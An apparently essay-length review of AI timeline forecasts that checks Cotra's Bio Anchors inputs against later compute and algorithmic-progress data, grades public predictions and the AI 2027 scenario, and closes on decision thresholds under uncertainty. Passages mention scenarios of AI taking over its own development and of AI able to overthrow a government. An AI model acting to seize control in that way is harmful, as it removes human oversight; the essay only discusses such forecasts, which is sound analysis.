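AI revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score, because customers pay for work they find useful. Epoch AI estimates that it grew almost fivefold in 2025. That growth surprised even a group in which half the members expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030. But customers can pay a lot for a tool that does only part of a job, so revenue doesn't show how much of the job AI still can't do.

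## A quantitative model checked against later data

Most tournament forecasters give a number and a few sentences of reasoning. A quantitative model shows all its calculations, so people can check its inputs long before they can check its forecast. Cotra's Bio Anchors report is the best-known such model, and by early 2026 there was enough data to see which of its inputs had been wrong.

### How the forecast works

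In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when an AI project could afford that much. A model is transformative if its copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody has trained such a model, so she uses the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considers six ways to estimate what it would take to produce something similar.

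| Hypothesis | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain performs while growing up, with an allowance for inferior design | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome: a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
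| Brain-like network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution: what all animals' nervous systems have performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is the simplest to reproduce. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

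The three brain-like networks carry most of the weight, and for them the sum is

operations = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples.

Cotra's central guess is that the model performs 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. The length of an example, called the "horizon", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, while learning to plan a long project might take months. With a horizon of nine hours, near the middle of the medium range, and 10¹⁴ examples, the total is 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it alone spreads the three networks over five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

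She then lowers the probability that training takes very little computation. AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft, used about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million to train. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She also assumes that if training takes more computation than the evolution hypothesis implies, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

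The second half of the forecast extends three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the hypothesis.

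Combining the two halves gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 80% interval therefore runs from 2031 to some time in the next century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What the inputs turned out to be

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) describes his successor to this model. The new model uses effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

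Davidson also allowed AI to speed up its own development. In his model, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, needs a ten-thousandth of the effective compute that full human-level AI needs. It therefore arrives sooner, attracts more investment and takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms. These changes moved the median about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s.

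Two years later, John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. In February 2026, Scott Alexander used this comparison in Astral Codex Ten to explain where Bio Anchors went wrong. By his account, effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. They were roughly right about spending growth and falling prices, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they had assumed would be about 30% a year but was about 200% (a tripling).

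Small differences in a yearly rate matter a great deal over a long distance. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the wait in years is

12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 years | 2050 |
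| 3.6 times | 22 years | 2042 |
| 5.8 times | 16 years | 2036 |
| 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |

The 2.5 in the first row is Crox's figure for the rate Davidson assumed, and it probably describes both models better than Alexander's 3.6. Cotra's three trends after 2025 multiply to about 2.4 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.3 for algorithms), and a rate of 2.5 reproduces her median almost exactly. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in physical computation alone, which may be the source of his figure for the models. If so, the models were less accurate than he says.

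The third row keeps the assumed 2.5 but raises algorithmic progress from 30% to 200%. That correction alone accounts for 14 of the 18 years between the first and last rows.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems published between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The newest system needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

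She then assumed slower algorithmic progress for a transformative model. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but not on training a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" about this adjustment and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast.

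Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but the forecast would still have been inaccurate without it, since using 68% instead of 30% in the simplified calculation gives 2044. The bigger problem was that the test measured progress at matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019, while systems at the frontier of AI were attempting much harder tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard ones, where many remain.

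One reader of the review suspected that Cotra had started from the answer, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to change some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he had considered this and come to believe it less, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only usable one at the time and left her little freedom. The reader answered that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and a simple increase in algorithmic progress was not among them. She therefore had other ways to reach an earlier date, which supports his point that the model was flexible but is little evidence about her motives.

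Superforecasters' inputs would have done no better than Cotra's. Hadshar put forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, the chance of transformative AI was only 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates suggested that some of these forecasts were wrong, even though the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and were forecasting an earlier date.

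### Why such a wide forecast gave so little to 2030

Bio Anchors spread its probability over most of a century but gave only about 8% to human-level AI arriving before 2030. Nearly all of the spread came from uncertainty about how much computation training would take. Cotra's estimate of that amount spanned more than a dozen orders of magnitude, but she treated how fast the world would reach any given amount as practically known.

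If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, it rises from 10²³ in 2020 to 10²⁷ in 2030, which is less than the median requirement under every one of her hypotheses. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it reaches about 2 × 10³³ by 2030. That is more than the median under the three hypotheses that require the least compute, which together have 35% of the weight, and it also exceeds part of the range under the medium-horizon hypothesis. So she could have given 2030 several times the probability by using a faster rate, without changing her uncertainty about the brain.

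Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism about two years after the report, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities, such as how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, rather than distributions that change over time. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

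A rough calculation shows how a distribution over growth rates might have changed Cotra's forecast. Suppose she had given a 25% chance to growth of 10.7 times a year and a 75% chance to the slower rate she used. The chance of arrival by 2032 is about 50% at the fast rate, based on the simplified sum, and about 11% at the slow rate, based on her published curve. The weighted average is about 21%, nearly double her figure, even with the slow rate considered three times as likely.

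Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast, along with a spreadsheet that let readers try their own numbers. But a sensitivity test exposes a weak input only if someone varies that input far enough. Moving the halving time for algorithms between two and three years, the range she had in mind, changes the result of the simplified calculation by less than four years, so anyone who tried only those values would have concluded that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

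The errors also did not cancel out. Algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed and training runs grew longer. Both changes make the forecast date earlier, and their effect compounded every year.

The blogger Nostalgebraist nearly found the problem in advance. He argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two numbers, mainly the continuing fall in the price of computing. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition.

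### How much the re-run proves

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 after Crox corrected it with Epoch AI's numbers. This oversimplifies the correction, because Crox changed two things.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for human-level AI | 2032 |
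| Both | late 2028 |

The first change uses measured trends. Crox puts growth at about 12 times a year, slightly above Alexander's figure. The second is a judgement about how close AI already was. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development and had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated the requirement at 2 × 10³², about four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶. He calls this the more debatable change, and the 2.5% estimate is hard to check.

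Crox then allowed for a slowdown, since companies cannot raise spending at the present rate for much longer, and drew up three scenarios. Full automation comes in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central and 2035 in the conservative, with a mean of 2030. The conservative scenario assumes that today's systems can do only 1% of the research tasks, that the remaining distance is a hundred times greater, and that growth in computation slows sharply. As of December 2026, there is no sign of the aggressive scenario coming true.

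So measured growth alone moves Davidson's date by about five and a half years, and reaching 2030 also required a new estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches current opinion, but this match is a weak test because Crox made his correction in 2025, when many people already expected such dates.

The fast rate may also not last. Crox expects serious shortages of electricity at around 10²⁹ physical operations per training run, and of data and chips at around 10³⁰. Growth of 10.7 times a year over twelve orders of magnitude would bring physical computation to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2032, within that range. If growth fell back to 2.5 times a year in 2030, the simplified calculation would give 2034 instead of 2032.

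### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Later evidence suggests that even a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year may be too low an estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and physical computation grows 3.6-fold, the twelve orders of magnitude take nine years, which gives 2029.

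At those rates, better algorithms contribute somewhat more to the growth in effective compute than extra computation does. The simplified calculation uses only the product of the two, so the split doesn't affect its result. But if most of the growth comes from algorithms, a shortage of electricity or money will slow AI less, unless researchers also need the extra computation for experiments that lead to better algorithms.

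Algorithmic progress is also harder to extrapolate than the price of chips, because people disagree about what it consists of. Epoch AI includes better training data and thinks the usual name is a bit of a misnomer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that using only part of a network for each piece of text made training two or three times as efficient, and that five other well-known refinements together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. These gains are small compared with a tripling every year. Newer models also use more computation to think before they answer. A contributor to the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that the cost of training is therefore no longer a good measure of the whole cost of an ability, since users pay for that extra computation when they run the model.

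### One bad input, or a bad method

Alexander draws a fairly hopeful lesson. He thinks Cotra was right that more computation would keep producing better AI, and notes that she predicted the size of 2025's largest training run almost exactly, when many people doubted that anyone would spend so much. Correcting two inputs, or even just the estimate of algorithmic progress, would have produced a forecast that still looked valuable six years later. But he concedes that the published date was wrong, and that one bad estimate can ruin a project that gets nearly everything else right.

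A critic on LessWrong replied that the method itself had failed. The critic argued that Cotra's date was bad, that Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier one was better, and that the report probably made people's decisions worse. The critic was especially unimpressed by the evolution hypothesis, in which worms perform most of the computation. Alexander had defended it by arguing that the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. In response, the critic imagined an economist who predicts ordinary growth, with a 10% chance of the Second Coming on one side and a 10% chance of generous aliens on the other. Even if these cancelled out, a prime minister would start to question the rest of the forecast.

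They also disagree about whether AI has developed as the model assumed. The critic points to reasoning models, which brought rapid gains from 2024 without the usual hundredfold increase in training. He considers this the kind of change that Yudkowsky had warned would upset such forecasts. Alexander thinks it was too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant agrees with Alexander, arguing that running a model for longer on each question soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

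The critic's case is strongest on the biological estimates. Alexander says they fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but nobody can measure the remaining distance. When Crox wanted a better requirement, he ignored brains and started from what current systems could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports another weakness, found by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far 2020's algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If the estimate does not depend on the state of AI in 2020, there is no good reason to start counting algorithmic progress from that year. Starting in 2000 would lower the requirement by more than two orders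 of magnitude at Cotra's rate of progress, and by more than nine at a tripling each year.

Alexander's case is strongest on the rest of the model. Because Cotra separated the requirement from the trends and published her reasons for each, Crox could replace the parts that had failed and see how much each one mattered. Nobody could do that with a forecaster's hunch, even an accurate one. The re-run supports dividing the question into measurable trends much more than it supports using brains to predict where those trends lead.

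Both sides write as if the forecast has already failed, although nobody has established that its target event has occurred. Some people say that human-level AI exists, but there is no agreement that AI has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A reader asked Alexander how he could count Davidson's forecast of 2043 as a miss when that year was still 17 years away. Alexander answered that the date depends on an assumed rate of algorithmic progress that is now known to be wrong, and admitted that this was a judgement call.

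Cotra's model gives little support to its old median once the growth rate is corrected. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year until 2030 and only 2.5 times a year after that, it will reach about 10⁴² FLOP by 2052. Cotra gave at most about a 15% chance that transformative AI would require that much. Transformative AI could still take until the 2050s, but the cause would probably have to be something her model leaves out, such as a ban, a shortage of data or a missing idea.

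## Public short-range forecasts and scenarios

Nobody can check Cotra's forecast yet, but many people have made public predictions about AI with deadlines of one to five years, and a good number of those deadlines have passed. The best-known failures came from scientists and company leaders who expected too much too soon, though most other forecasters have lately underestimated progress.

### Calls that came too early

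In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The website AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent predictions, counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country is short of them. Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that Hinton admits his predictions about jobs were wrong.

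The number of employed radiologists is more direct evidence against Hinton's advice than against his forecast. He predicted what software would be able to do, but demand for radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order, who may sign a diagnosis, and how much of the job is something other than reading images. Even if a program had beaten radiologists at reading scans in 2021, most of them could have kept their jobs. The forecast was also too early, since no program could do a radiologist's whole job that year.

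Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The review *2025 in AI predictions* judges this claim mostly false, but hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". AI had not met that definition by early December 2026. Musk's predicted date has stayed about a year away, and he has not sounded less confident over time.

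According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months, which put the deadline at September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* calls the forecast false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is the wrong measure. The commonly repeated version also leaves out whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast looks more late than wrong for them. Yet AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. Many listeners probably took "90% of code" to mean close to 90% of a programmer's work, and that has not happened.

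Most of the short-range forecasts in two records of this kind were wrong, but neither is a representative sample. *2025 in AI predictions* rates ten of twelve statements about 2025 as false or mostly false, nine of them because they overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true, Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both lists consist of statements that somebody found striking, and people who expect an uneventful year rarely announce it.

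Company leaders are also a selected group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If so, these leaders would tend to be optimistic whether or not they were right, which makes their optimism weak evidence but doesn't show that they are wrong.

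### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd has made the broadest comparison of recent forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the following 18 months. He checked the article's figures and the forecasts he had made from August 2025 as a member of the LEAP panel, where superforecasters, other experts and members of the public answered the same questions. He also examined a survey of AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario and statements by company leaders.

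He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
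| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: median about 2054; Todd: 7% likely by the end of 2027 | Solution announced in September 2026 |

(The Forecasting Research Institute recorded 33% rather than 53% on the programming test's hard problems at about the same time, which would still have beaten Todd's forecast.)

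Mathematics surprised people most. The researchers' median comes from a survey of more than 1,000 respondents that Grace's team ran in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, the one about the equations of fluid motion, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open problems. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

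Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. He gives two main reasons for the errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may double again to 8% instead of rising to 6%. Three more doublings would then take it to 64%, while three more equal steps would take it to only 12%.

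A forecaster can correct the second mistake. The first may not have been a mistake, because someone who thinks two trends are equally likely is right to forecast something in between, even though that forecast will miss whichever trend continues. Eighteen months of results show which trend continued, but they are weak evidence of whether people should have known. The misses are also not independent, since one unexpectedly good year for AI would produce nearly all of them.

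The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. People design benchmarks around tasks AI cannot do yet, so scores have much more room to rise than to fall. Todd says that he and most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there has been none. The superforecasters would have looked much better in a comparison with more questions about jobs and fewer about mathematics.

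His conclusion that he was too cautious also fits a position he already held, and it is convenient for someone accused of hype. A reader would want someone with the opposite view to choose the questions next time. He does report a forecast that may turn out too high, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

His verdict on company leaders is the least secure part. He suggests that people would have done pretty well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. This rule multiplies the wait by one to three, which is tolerable for a six-month forecast but not for a longer one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as expecting AI better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". Amodei said this in January 2025, so the rule would give any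 date from 2026 to 2034.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors expected events to move more slowly than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, that his median had already slipped to 2028, and that the scenario was perhaps "an 80th percentile fast" one, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

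Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantity the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. A pace of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is a pace of about a third as a simple ratio of times. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion, so the pace for revenue was slightly above 1.

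They then combined the results by category, which stops a category with many predictions from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they reported "roughly 65%". Averaging the individual predictions, which they consider a worse method, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A pace turns into a date by division:

months in reality = months in the scenario ÷ pace.

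The scenario's rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication, in December 2027, and at 75%, about 28 months after, in August 2027.

By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in what they counted, because the August version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The dropped predictions included one of the worst misses. The scenario had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

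How accurate a forecast appears can depend as much on the baseline as on the data. The length of programming tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown by the published curve, which contained an error.

Several predictions cannot sensibly be assigned a pace. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but this had not happened by August. American companies' security was also weaker than the scenario assumed. Among the numerical predictions, the one for public concern about AI was the furthest off. The forecasters graded their own predictions, although they published the spreadsheet.

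A single multiplier has a more serious problem, because the first two years of *AI 2027* mostly extend existing trends, while the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, which speeds up AI again. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace in the first part is therefore weak evidence about whether the second part will happen at all.

### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, meaning AI that matches top experts in nearly everything. Some early figures were reconstructed from remarks they made at the time.

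| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both forecasts moved later during 2025, only partly because of events. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, writing as ryan_greenblatt (2025), said he had thought AI might manage eight-hour programming tasks by that August. Progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, but not that fast. Much of the rest of the shift came from corrections to forecasting methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for fully automated programming three to five years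 later, mainly because it had a better way to model AI's contribution to AI research.

The move back to earlier dates in April 2026 also relied on both data and judgement. The AI Futures Project cited new models that had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from AI that can handle three-year programming tasks to one-year tasks, because a new model from Anthropic had impressed him.

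In August three of the authors published forecasts for fully automated programming.

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasters are colleagues using the same model. Their early dates differ by five months and their late dates by forty years. Lifland's error bars are very wide, but he still gives a 10% probability to the following ten months.

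On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define such a researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

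Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

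When a result is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. Someone who fully believed the 4% should then raise it only to 20%. The authors evidently trusted METR's estimate more than their own model, which may be sensible, since they say they cannot yet explain where the model went wrong. But it makes the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain measurement.

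They did check it against simpler methods, which extended recent trends in AI's research judgement, in staff's reports of how much AI helps them, and in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. These gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The methods overlap, because much of their data covers the same company over the same few months.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back within 19 months. He and his colleagues had stressed since April 2025 that they could not confidently predict a specific year, so it doesn't fit well to call the later date a retreat, as newspapers did, or to call the return a vindication, as they now could.

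### A five-year forecast from 2021

Readers can now check all of *What 2026 looks like*, a predecessor to *AI 2027*, against events. Kokotajlo posted this year-by-year account of how he expected AI to develop on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His median for AGI at the time was about 2029, so the account covered the years he expected to lead up to it.

Much of the story has proved accurate. He expected companies to turn large language models into chatbots by 2022, to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and to chain many model calls together to work through problems in steps. He expected a rush of investment into applications that mostly did not work yet. He also foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips.

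He underestimated the pace of some advances. In his story, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but a Meta system did so in 2022. AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026 also go far beyond anything in the story. He overestimated AI persuasion most. He wrote at length about AI-driven propaganda and censorship that would split the internet into separate political territories, but AI propaganda has been much less effective than he feared.

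The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 story is good evidence that somebody could forecast AI's general direction five years ahead, which many people at the time would have denied. It is weaker evidence that Kokotajlo in particular can be trusted about the next five. A story has no probabilities to score, and readers can easily give it credit for a loose match. People also remember this story because it turned out well, and have forgotten the other scenarios from 2021. Kokotajlo regards *AI 2027* as more speculative because it has to describe AI that accelerates its own development, which the 2021 story did not.

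### What accuracy about capabilities supports

Forecasters' track records look very different depending on whether they were predicting what AI can do, what customers pay for it, or how it changes the economy.

Most groups predicted slower progress in AI abilities than occurred, while *AI 2027* was too fast by about a quarter or a third, and the boldest individuals were too fast by much more. Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Insiders can still overestimate revenue, as OpenAI's was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections in October. Cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Neither GDP nor employment has changed much, and radiologists are still in demand. AI Forecast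 Ledger lists OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described this pattern by saying that models become more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes him and largely agrees, but notes that revenue growth is evidence against this view.

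Correct predictions about capabilities therefore support an early date for human-level AI only to the extent that people who expect a late date predicted something else, and often they did not. In 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett said he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. He also expected that by then American economic growth would not have passed 15% in any year and the share of Americans in the labour force would not have halved. If events keep resembling the scenario until 2029, both he and Kokotajlo will have been right, and the resemblance will be no reason to believe one over the other about what follows.

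People whose late dates relied on slow progress in mathematics could now make the reasonable but new argument that mathematics was easier for AI than ordinary work, because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a project went well.

How much the record helps also depends on how human-level AI is defined. People who mean AI that passes every intellectual test can rely on it quite heavily, but those who mean AI that can do nearly all cognitive work need evidence about long, messy tasks, where progress has been harder to measure and Hinton's and Amodei's predictions proved wrong. METR's estimate is more relevant here than any benchmark because it concerns how much faster a company working on real projects is moving. If the speed-up is still growing a year from now, Barnett's position will be much harder to hold. If it stalls near its present level, the dates in *AI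 2027* will have to move later again.

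## Acting on a forecast that spans decades

Governments, companies and people choosing careers have to make decisions before events show whether Kokotajlo or Barnett is right. Sometimes they should carry on as they are, but the width of a forecast that runs from next year into the next century is not a reason to. Many people think it is, because such a wide forecast looks useless for making decisions.

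### The chance at which preparing pays

Suppose preparing costs 1 unit, perhaps a million pounds for a large hospital, and would avoid a loss of 20 units if human-level AI arrives within ten years. If the hospital does nothing, its expected loss is 20 times the probability of early arrival, p. Preparing is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1,

or when p is above 5%. The threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avoid. If preparing would avoid only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%.

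This calculation does not include the width of the forecast. Two forecasters with lognormal distributions could both give a 20% chance of arrival within ten years, one with an 80% interval of 8 to 29 years and the other with an 80% interval of 5 to 242 years. Both should expect to lose 4 units by doing nothing, so both should spend 1 unit to prepare, although the second knows far less about the date. Widening a forecast changes the decision only if it moves the probability of early arrival across the threshold.

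People who disagree about dates can therefore agree about what to do. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil discuss whether AI will speed up its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks this is about 20% likely, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely. They agree that either probability is high enough to call for a serious plan. Their disagreement should matter only for measures whose break-even probability lies between their estimates. For example, a measure that costs 7 units and avoids a loss of 20 is worth taking only if the loss is more than 35% likely. However, they disagree about pausing AI development, which Erdil thinks is premature.

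A danger can justify precautions even if it probably won't happen. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He still wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

### When the chance itself is unclear

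A person may think her evidence supports only a range, such as a 1% to 30% chance of early arrival. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.2 to 6 units, compared with 1 unit for preparing. The 5% threshold lies inside her range, so she needs a rule for deciding.

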